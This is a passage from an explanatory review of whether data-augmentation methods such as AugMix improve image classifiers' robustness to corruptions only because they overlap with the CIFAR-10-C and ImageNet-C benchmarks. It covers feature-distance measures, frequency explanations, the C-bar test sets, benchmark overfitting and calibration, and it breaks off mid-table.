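The narrow scheme is closer to the corruption under MMD, but the broad scheme is closer under MSD because one of its samples falls near the corruption. AugMix is a broad scheme in this sense. MSD also tends to fall as a scheme gains operations, because a sample then has more ways to fall near any given corruption, so MSD measures a scheme's variety as well as its resemblance to the corruption.

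### The experiment with 512 schemes

Mintun and colleagues formed every subset of AugMix's nine operations, from none to all nine, which gives $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. For each scheme, they measured the MSD to each corruption in CIFAR-10-C and the error of a WideResNet trained with that scheme. They then calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if sorting the schemes by distance gives the same order as sorting by error, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

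Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in their *Supplemental Material*, give the full results, with distances from two different feature networks.

| Corruption | WideResNet features | VGG features |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
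| Frosted glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the WideResNet features, the correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. MMD, by contrast, usually correlated poorly with error.

Although variety also lowers MSD, two pairs of operations and corruptions suggest that the correlation reflects more than the benefit of having more operations. Solarize and impulse noise both put bright pixels into the image, though in different ways. Including solarize brought schemes much closer to impulse noise but made little difference to their distance from motion blur. Horizontal shifting brought schemes closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Variety alone would not produce such specific effects.

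Mintun and colleagues also placed three published methods on the same plots, and these mostly followed the same trend: Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment, and AugMix without its consistency loss. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, as one would expect, but it also resembled frosted glass blur, which looks grainy because it shuffles nearby pixels at random. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur. For this comparison, Mintun and colleagues deliberately kept the AutoAugment operations that researchers normally remove because they overlap with the benchmark.

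The measure fails in some cases, such as brightness, where the correlation is only 0.27. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single statistic that varies a lot between images, so the features may represent it badly. Averaging could make this worse. If brightening raises a feature by 3 on a dark photograph and lowers it by 3 on a light one, the average change is zero, the same as for an operation that does nothing. Brightness changes also cause little error for the measure to predict. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues report that an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 96.3% on clean images to 94.9% after a change in brightness.

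MSD fails differently on fog. The correlation over the 512 schemes is a fairly high 0.68, but MSD did not predict AutoAugment's error. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment raised accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 94.6%, even without its brightness and contrast operations, so it seems to help in a way MSD misses. In the feature space, impulse noise is also far from a similar speckling that Mintun and colleagues later used in their C-bar test sets. They think this may be because one adds bright pixels and the other dark ones.

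### How few augmentations are enough

A correlation across schemes can't show that closeness to the corruptions causes the lower error, but an experiment in the supplement comes nearer to showing this. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random AugMix transformations and ranked them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. They spread the ranking evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity so that no single corruption dominated it. They then trained networks on a fixed subset of these transformations, which they chose from the closest, from the farthest, or at random.

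An ordinary AugMix run would use about 5 million different transformations, but about 1,000 random ones were enough to match its error. With only about 100 of the closest ones, the network did slightly better than with full AugMix. Using the closest transformations lowered error by around one percentage point, while using the farthest raised it by around five.

This is probably the best evidence that resemblance matters, because all three subsets come from the same nine operations and the researchers controlled which transformations each network saw. It isn't quite conclusive, since the transformations farthest from the corruptions may also be more extreme or less varied, and either could raise the error.

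Training with only the closest transformations works just slightly better than full AugMix, which produces such closely matching images only some of the time. Adding operations that resemble other kinds of damage should therefore reduce accuracy on the original corruptions very little, which is an argument for broad augmentation schemes.

### Weak points in the evidence

The 512 schemes are less independent than their number suggests, because they are all built from the same nine operations and each operation appears in exactly half of them. Suppose that only one operation mattered for a given corruption, and that every scheme containing it had both a smaller distance and a lower error than every scheme without it. The rank correlation between distance and error would then be about 0.75, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. A high value in the table could therefore come mainly from one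 operation that is close to the corruption, as solarize is to impulse noise. That would be good evidence about the pair but weaker evidence for a general law.

The feature extractor is also a trained network, and its last hidden layer feeds directly into its category scores. Two operations that change this layer in the same way tend to cause the same mistakes, whether or not they look alike to people. In the main experiment, the feature extractor used to measure distances had the same design as the networks under test. The VGG results show that the pattern doesn't depend on that design, though VGG was also trained on CIFAR-10.

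"Perceptual similarity" here means similarity as measured by a network's responses, and the network may be responding to some simpler property that the operations share. This matters more for the explanation than for the practical objection, where it may not matter much. If networks respond to two operations in the same way, training on one should help with the other, and a benchmark gain may still be specific to the benchmark.

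### Other ways to measure overlap

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, made a similar comparison with a network that had learned its features without category labels. Their augmentation method, PRIME, applies random filters, smooth warps and color changes, and blends the results much as AugMix does. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For every corrupted copy of a photograph in ImageNet-C, they then found the closest augmented version of that photograph. Working one photograph at a time avoids the averaging that may have hurt MSD on brightness.

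| Training images | Average distance to nearest (× 1,000) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 25.4 | 38.1% |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 48.3% |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 55.0% |

The order fits the similarity account, although three rows can't establish much. Without blending, the distances rose to 20.6 for AugMix and 10.6 for PRIME. Modas and colleagues show examples in which blending filtered copies imitates changes in brightness and contrast, blending warped copies imitates zoom blur, and blending recolored copies produces something like noise. So blending, which accounted for roughly a quarter of AugMix's gain on CIFAR-10-C, also brings the training images closer to the test corruptions.

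Modas and colleagues see this as a strength. They want an augmentation method to cover as much of the space of possible distortions as it can, and they take resemblance to the ImageNet-C corruptions as a sign of good coverage. Mintun and colleagues see much the same evidence as a reason for caution. Which view is right depends on whether the method also covers distortions outside the benchmark, and distances to the benchmark's own corruptions don't measure that.

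Another approach avoids feature spaces altogether. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, count two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one makes a network more robust to the other. They define the robustness $R_c^m$ of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. They train one network on corruption $c_1$, another on $c_2$ and a third, standard one on clean images only. The overlap is

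$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{std}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{std}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{std}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{std}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the robustness gained by training on the other corruption, divided by the robustness gained by training on the corruption itself. Suppose the standard network's robustness to $c_2$ is 0.5, training on $c_2$ raises it to 0.9, and training on $c_1$ raises it to 0.7. The first fraction is then 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the second is 0.4, the overlap is 0.45.

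This directly measures what the objection is about, but it takes a lot of computation. Laugros and colleagues trained 30 networks to compare the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with one another, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially. Two corruptions that Laugros and colleagues designed themselves did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere inside it.

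They then tested existing networks on these two corruptions. The scores are corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
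| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods did better than standard training on ImageNet-C, but three of them did worse than standard training on both new corruptions. The fourth, AugMix, gained a little on borders and nothing on obstructions. This supports the objection's conclusion without relying on any network's features. The test is severe, though, because Laugros and colleagues chose the two corruptions for having no overlap.

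### Frequency as a rival explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, are low frequencies, and fine detail, such as fur or film grain, is high frequencies. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that the frequencies a corruption affects explain which augmentations help with it. For a corruption $C$ and image $X$, the corruption adds $C(X) - X$, and they measure how much of this change is fine detail:

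$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\|H(C(X) - X)\|^2}{\|C(X) - X\|^2}$$

where $H$ keeps only the high frequencies. The share is relatively large for noise and small for fog and contrast. On this account, training on noisy images teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. That should help with any corruption that mainly damages fine detail, and hurt with those that damage coarse structure.

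Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy for some of the corruptions.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

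Training on noise greatly improved accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression, although neither looks much like noise. These are also two of the three corruptions on which MSD did worst. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the 512 schemes contained no noise, but frequency seems to explain something that visual resemblance doesn't.

Yin and colleagues also put a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail from every image. Without noise in training, the network's accuracy rose to 74.5% on shot noise and 91.6% on pixelation, but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. Training with noise produces much the same pattern, which supports the idea that the pattern comes from ignoring fine detail.

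However, their account failed one of their own tests. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped with fog, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest. Yin and colleagues suggest that high and low frequencies aren't equivalent. A network can ignore the fine detail in high frequencies, but it can't ignore low frequencies because they hold most of a photograph's content.

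The harm from noise-like training may not be inevitable either. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut accuracy on fog to 72.6%. But Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* that one version improved performance on every type of corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

The two accounts predict the following for four of these experiments. Resemblance is judged by eye because most of these pairs have no published MSD.

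| Training | Test | Prediction from resemblance | Prediction from frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid shifted copies | Motion blur | Helps | Helps | Clear improvement |
| Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Little effect | Helps | 80.1% to 90.8% |
| Gaussian noise | Fog | Little effect | Hurts | 90.0% to 71.9% |
| Noise with fog's frequencies | Fog | Little effect | Helps | 90.0% to 75.5% |

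Both accounts predict the first result, because overlaying shifted copies resembles motion blur and also weakens fine detail, as motion blur does. The frequency account predicts the next two better. Neither account predicts the last. More generally, the resemblance account doesn't explain why an augmentation would do harm.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues fits well with the idea that augmentation helps more when the test corruption resembles those used in training. They trained networks on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, probably because other kinds of noise remained in training. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although a larger gain was possible, since AutoAugment reached 94.6%.

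The two accounts are compatible, and Mintun and colleagues accept that frequency can affect error independently of resemblance. Hendrycks and colleagues' frequency test on AugMix shows why both accounts may be needed. They added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The ordinary network's error exceeded 80% at high frequencies, while AugMix was far more robust to middle and high frequencies and stayed robust to low ones. The test doesn't explain how shifts, slants and tone changes produce this robustness without any noise in training. One possible explanation is that the blended copies look like the corruptions.

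### Coverage close to the original image

In a newer theory, whether augmentations resemble the test corruptions plays no role. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentations work by filling in the area immediately around each training image. A network that classifies these near-copies correctly should also be less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, a property called a flat minimum. From this they derive an upper limit on the error under changed conditions. The limit depends on how far the test images differ from the *original* training images and how wide an area the augmentations fill.

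On CIFAR-10-C, the results partly fit. AugMix often produces images very close to the original, and it cut the error from 30.5% to 15.2%. DeepAugment and a style-changing method produced almost no such images and gave no real improvement. But PixMix, which blends in other pictures and produces fewer near-copies than AugMix, had the lowest error, 10.6%.

The ImageNet-C results are harder to reconcile with the theory. AugMix and DeepAugment produced near-copies about equally often, but DeepAugment cut the error from 69.4% to 56.7%, while AugMix cut it only to 69.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a large gain from AugMix on ImageNet-C, so something about this training run may have been unusual. The theory also doesn't cover mixup, because mixup changes the labels.

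The three accounts' predictions differ most for corruptions that look unlike anything in training. If the gains depend on resemblance, they should shrink on these corruptions, especially for narrow methods such as Patch Gaussian. If they depend on spatial frequency, training on noise should still help wherever the new corruption mainly damages fine detail. If they depend on coverage close to the original image, AugMix should keep most of its advantage.

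## How much of the gain survives on corruptions chosen to be different?

Mintun and colleagues built two new test sets, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C), to test performance on unfamiliar corruptions. Each contains ten corruptions that are as unlike the original 15 as possible but about equally hard for an ordinary network.

### Building the C-bar test sets

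They began with 30 corruptions adapted from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, blurs, color distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture. Each came in ten levels of severity, and people could still recognize the image at every level.

Simply picking the most distant corruptions would probably have favored the harshest ones. To avoid this, Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities, and admitted only those on which the baseline network's average error was within 1% of its error on the original benchmark. They then measured how far each candidate set was from the original:

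$$d(\text{new}, \text{C}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \,\in\, \text{new}}\Bigl[\min_{c' \in\, \text{C}} \|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|\Bigr]$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average effect of corruption $c$ on a network's features, as in the MMD measure. Because of the minimum, a corruption counts as distant only if it is far from all the original ones. A corruption 9 units from Gaussian noise but only 2 from fog, the nearest original, would have a distance of 2. Mintun and colleagues ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each contributed to these distances on average and kept the top ten.

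| Test set | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Both | blue sample noise, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles |
| ImageNet-C-bar only | plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, caustic refraction |
| CIFAR-10-C-bar only | circular motion blur, lines, pinch and twirl, ripple, transverse chromatic aberration |

Mintun and colleagues chose their procedure for selecting corruptions before they looked at any augmentation's results, so they did not select corruptions based on where AugMix or competing methods failed.

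However, the procedure maximizes distance from the old corruptions, not from the augmentations, so an augmentation can still resemble a new corruption. For example, AugMix includes rotation, and overlaying several rotated copies of a picture should produce something much like circular motion blur. AugMix halved the error on that corruption, from 11.8% to 5.9%. MSD also correlated strongly with error on many of the CIFAR-10-C-bar corruptions. So some of the gain that survives on C-bar may also come from resemblance.

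### What each method kept

The table gives average error rates. The retained share is a method's improvement over the baseline on C-bar divided by its improvement on the original benchmark. Mintun and colleagues report the errors and how much they rise, but not the retained shares, which are calculated here from their numbers.

| Training | Error, original | Error, C-bar | Gain, original | Gain, C-bar | Retained share |
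|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 12% |
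| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Baseline | 27.0% | 27.1% | | | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |

Every augmentation did worse on C-bar than on the original benchmark, but all of them still beat the baseline. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix was 4.2 points ahead of Patch Gaussian, which had also fallen behind AutoAugment.

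The small shares are imprecise. Patch Gaussian's gain of 1.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar is the difference between two averages whose individual runs vary by 0.4 and 0.2 points. The ANT and DeepAugment models, with or without AugMix, came already trained from earlier papers, with only one run each. Their training settings also differed, so part of their gain could come from those settings.

These results fit the resemblance account fairly well. Patch Gaussian adds one kind of distortion and keeps little of its gain, while the broader schemes keep more than half. Coverage close to the original image would also explain AugMix's result, but not why DeepAugment kept about the same share. Stylized-ImageNet fits the resemblance account less well, because its painted pictures don't resemble any of the corruptions. In line with the frequency account, Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized-ImageNet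 mainly changes texture and so helps mostly with damage to fine detail, which is less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

### Is C-bar simply harder to improve on?

Matching the two sets' difficulty for one baseline doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for other networks. As a control, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation.

| Model | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
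|---|---|---|---|
| Large ResNeXt trained on loosely labeled images | 38.1% | 39.2% | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% | +0.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% | −2.8 |

The models show no consistent loss, and three do better on C-bar. The transformer beats the baseline ResNet-50 by 13.6 points on ImageNet-C and by 16.6 on C-bar. So C-bar leaves room for improvement, and the augmented models' losses are probably related to augmentation.

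The table's comparison of Noisy Student with the plain EfficientNet-B0 weakens the control. Noisy Student trains a network on another network's labels for extra images, and also uses augmentation. It gains 3.6 points over EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on C-bar, so it keeps 33% of its gain, no more than Stylized-ImageNet does.

### How much depends on two corruptions

An average over ten corruptions can depend heavily on one or two of them. All the augmentations helped considerably with blue sample noise, but almost none helped with sparkles or inverse sparkles. Only AutoAugment had a clear gain on checkerboard, perhaps because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the picture, much like the squares that checkerboard hides.

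Mintun and colleagues recalculated the ImageNet averages without blue sample noise and checkerboard, which left eight corruptions. The baseline's error was then 57.4%, AutoAugment's 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, so almost none of either method's gain remained. AugMix's error was 54.3%, which reduces the share of its gain that survives from 60% to about 35%. DeepAugment with AugMix had an error of 49.8%, and its share falls less, from 55% to about 44%.

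Dropping corruptions on which a method did well will always make it look worse, so the lower shares are not necessarily better estimates. But there is a separate reason to doubt blue sample noise, because its speckling looks like impulse noise despite its large measured distance. It accounts for 2.5 points of AugMix's 5.3-point gain on ImageNet-C-bar.

On CIFAR-10-C-bar, all of Patch Gaussian's gain comes from it. Without it, Patch Gaussian's average error is 25.5%, against 25.4% for the baseline, partly because the method raises the error on chromatic aberration (colored fringes around objects) from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix still gains 8.7 points, 55% of its original gain. So the evidence that AugMix generalizes beyond the benchmark seems fairly solid on CIFAR-10 and weaker on ImageNet.

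### Later results on both benchmarks

Researchers have since tested many other methods on C-bar. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proposes blending training photographs with fractals and with images that strongly activate a network's neurons. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a mixture of real and computer-generated photographs, repainting some of them in the styles of paintings, and applying TrivialAugment, which picks operations at random from AutoAugment's set. Both papers and the PRIME paper by Modas and colleagues include AugMix for comparison, so we can check whether AugMix's retained share is stable across the three.

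| Study | Dataset | AugMix gain, original | AugMix gain, C-bar | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (PixMix) | CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 71% |
| Siedel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 80% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (PixMix) | CIFAR-100 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 74% |
| Siedel and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 78% |
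| Mintun and colleagues | ImageNet | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Modas and colleagues | ImageNet | 9.1 | 6.5 | 71% |
| Modas and colleagues | 100 ImageNet categories | 11.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
| Siedel and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 11.5 | 3.0 | 26% |

The retained share is between 70% and 80% in all five CIFAR rows but ranges from 26% to 71% on ImageNet and its smaller versions. Some of this variation is probably an artifact. On TinyImageNet, the baseline classifies 24.7% of the original corrupted images correctly and 31.0% of the C-bar ones, so the two sets are no longer equally difficult. Because the retained share depends on the dataset and baseline as well as the method, a single figure for AugMix would be misleading.

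C-bar also helps test whether PRIME's closeness to the ImageNet-C corruptions reflects good coverage. On ImageNet, PRIME beats AugMix by 6.7 points on the original corruptions and by 3.1 on C-bar. PRIME's gains do carry over to other corruptions, as Modas and colleagues conclude, but its advantage over AugMix shrinks by more than half.

Siedel and colleagues' results also support the finding that noise training carries over poorly. They added noise to random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, and left out every type of noise found in the test sets. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 12.2 points on the original corruptions but by only 3.0 on C-bar. Their own method kept 79% of its gain on CIFAR-10, 65% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on TinyImageNet.

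A 2026 result shows why averaging several benchmarks can hide the problem. *Suppress and Diversify* describes a method that keeps a network's early filters whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the other early filters with altered copies of those it keeps. The scores are mean corruption errors.

| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C, before → after | ImageNet-C-bar, before → after |
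|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Mixup | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |

When combined with an augmentation, the method improved the ImageNet-C score by 2.6 to 4.7 points and made almost no difference on C-bar. The paper's main score still shows a clear improvement in every row because it averages four benchmarks, one of which applies the original 15 corruptions to a different set of photographs. With ConvNeXt, however, the method improved both the ImageNet-C and C-bar scores by about 3 points.

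### Has C-bar become a target?

C-bar is now another published list of corruptions, and new methods can fit it by design or by accident. PixMix is the case that most invites this suspicion. It cut the error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix reached only 56.5% in the same experiments. The gain is very uneven:

| ImageNet-C-bar corruption | Baseline error | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
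| Concentric sine waves | 86% | 83% | 48% |
| Single-frequency noise | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| Plasma noise | 77% | 71% | 48% |
| Blue sample noise | 62% | 51% | 40% |
| Inverse sparkles | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| Brown noise | 45% | 42% | 34% |
| Checkerboard | 55% | 48% | 48% |
| Sparkles | 38% | 36% | 33% |
| Perlin noise | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| Caustic refraction | 48% | 45% | 44% |

The corruptions in the top four rows account for nearly three quarters of PixMix's improvement. All four lay a pattern or texture over the photograph, as PixMix does in training. Its fractals are full of repeated swirls, and its neuron images come from the early layers of networks, which typically respond to stripes and simple textures. The overlap between these corruptions and PixMix's training images looks considerable by eye.

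In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues list noise-based methods separately because these may have an unfair advantage on ImageNet-C, but they do not measure how close their own pictures are to the C-bar corruptions. Nothing in the paper suggests that they chose the pictures with C-bar in mind, and PixMix also did better than AugMix on the original benchmark. The overlap could easily be accidental, but it would affect the score in the same way.

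Random erasing shows a similar effect. In the experiments of Siedel and colleagues, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points on the original corruptions and by 7.9 on C-bar. A combination of mixup and CutMix gained 3.1 and 9.8 points. These retained shares of several hundred percent probably arise because CIFAR-10-C-bar includes corruptions that hide parts of the image, such as checkerboard, while the original benchmark has no such corruptions. They are therefore weak evidence that the methods generalize especially well. In the PixMix experiments on ImageNet, most of CutMix's small gain on C-bar came from checkerboard.

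Mintun and colleagues anticipated the general problem when they compared corruption robustness to an ordinary learning task, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. They recommend using validation corruptions that are dissimilar from the test corruptions. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to meet this requirement.

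### Calibration on C-bar

There is little evidence on whether the calibration gains survive. Mintun and colleagues, Modas and colleagues, Siedel and colleagues, and *Suppress and Diversify* report only classification error in their C-bar tests. The exception is the PixMix paper, which gives RMS calibration error on both benchmarks. Its CIFAR-10 results follow, with retained shares calculated as before. The AugMix networks were trained without the consistency loss. Outlier Exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images.

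| Training | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, C-bar | Retained calibration gain | Retained accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.7% | 22.4% | | |
| AutoAugment | 14.8% | 16.6% | 73% | 48% |
| AugMix | 9.4% | 12.6% | 74% | 71% |
| PixMix | 3.7% | 5.3% | 90% | 76% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.0% | 13.2% | 95% | 23% |
| Mixup | 12.1% | 10.9% | 108% | 80% |

AugMix loses about a quarter of its calibration gain and a similar share of its accuracy gain, so the overlap objection seems to apply to its calibration as well. Mixup loses none of its calibration gain. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where AugMix keeps 68% of its calibration gain and mixup keeps 99%.

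The ImageNet results are harder to compare because Mintun and colleagues matched the two benchmarks for error but not for calibration. The baseline's calibration error is 12.0% on ImageNet-C and 20.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, so ImageNet-C may understate how poorly calibrated an ordinary network is under corruption. Relative to the baseline, AugMix cut calibration error by 23% on ImageNet-C and 28% on ImageNet-C-bar, and mixup cut it by 39% and 36%. These results show little sign that either method's gain depends on overlap with ImageNet-C. PixMix cut calibration error by 48% and 72%, but it probably overlaps with ImageNet-C-bar, so the second figure is doubtful.

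On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure and mixup keep nearly all of their calibration gain on C-bar, although Outlier Exposure barely improves accuracy on either set of corruptions. Their effect on the network's confidence evidently does not depend much on which corruptions are in the test. Both methods could be lowering confidence on every image without recognizing damaged ones. That gain would carry over to C-bar, since the baseline is about equally miscalibrated on both sets. Mixup's results on clean CIFAR-10 images are consistent with this explanation, with a calibration error of 12.5% against 6.4% for the baseline.

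## Do calibration gains under corruption merely follow accuracy gains?

An overconfident network can become better calibrated by classifying more images correctly. If its confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy on corrupted images rises from 75% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 20 percentage points to 10. AugMix and mixup both raise accuracy on corrupted images, so some of their calibration gain probably arises this way. The size of that share matters for the overlap objection, because the evidence for the objection is mostly about accuracy.

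### The arithmetic of overconfidence

If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula change nothing, and the sum reduces to the difference between two overall averages:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\bigr) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

One more point of accuracy then lowers ECE exactly as much as one point less of average confidence.

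The formula needs a correction if the network is underconfident in some bins. Let $U$ be the sum of the gaps in those bins, each weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Underconfidence lowers the difference between the averages but raises ECE, so

$$ECE = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} + 2U$$

In the example with ten invented predictions, average confidence was 0.76, accuracy was 0.60 and $U$ was 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Adding the difference between confidence and accuracy, 0.16, to $2U$, 0.04, gives 0.20, the same ECE as before.

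ECE is therefore never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a version of this bound in terms of a network's confidence when it is wrong and its uncertainty when it is right. A network's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the network is overconfident at every confidence level.

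A signed version of ECE can reveal underconfidence. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) both define one by leaving out the absolute values, which gives accuracy minus average confidence. If the signed score has the same magnitude as ordinary ECE, all the errors go in one direction. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports both scores because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the signed one.

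### Splitting the gains on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with nine methods. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced mixup.) They averaged results over three training runs and all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Their own method, FGR, removes fine detail from 5% of the training images and adjusts training steps that would worsen calibration on clean images.

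The table shows the reported accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10-C for five of the methods, before temperature scaling. The other columns are estimates calculated here, assuming that every network was overconfident in every bin. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | Fall in ECE | From accuracy | From confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
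| Standard | 74.05 | 23.51 | 97.56 | | | |
| Label smoothing | 73.65 | 16.42 | 90.07 | 7.09 | −0.40 | 7.49 |
| Mixup | 75.41 | 14.80 | 90.21 | 8.71 | 1.36 | 7.35 |
| AugMix | 82.49 | 11.03 | 93.52 | 12.48 | 8.44 | 4.04 |
| FGR | 75.12 | 9.02 | 84.14 | 14.49 | 1.07 | 13.42 |

On this estimate, higher accuracy accounts for about two thirds of AugMix's improvement but only about one sixth of mixup's. Mixup's implied confidence is almost the same as that of label smoothing, which lowers confidence without blending images.

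The assumption seems reasonable for the standard network. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* also found convolutional networks to be overconfident, though it did not test these ones. The assumption is less safe for mixup, which made networks underconfident on clean images in earlier experiments and may do the same on mild corruptions. If mixup's $U$ were 2 points, its average confidence would be 86.2% instead of 90.2%, and it would have lowered confidence by 11.4 points instead of 7.4. So if the assumption fails for mixup, lower confidence probably played an even larger part.

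The two columns of the split also don't represent independent causes, because training that makes corrupted images easier to recognize may raise both the network's accuracy and its confidence on them.

On CIFAR-100-C, lower confidence plays a larger part in AugMix's gain:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | Share of ECE gain from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.44 | 41.21 | 89.65 | |
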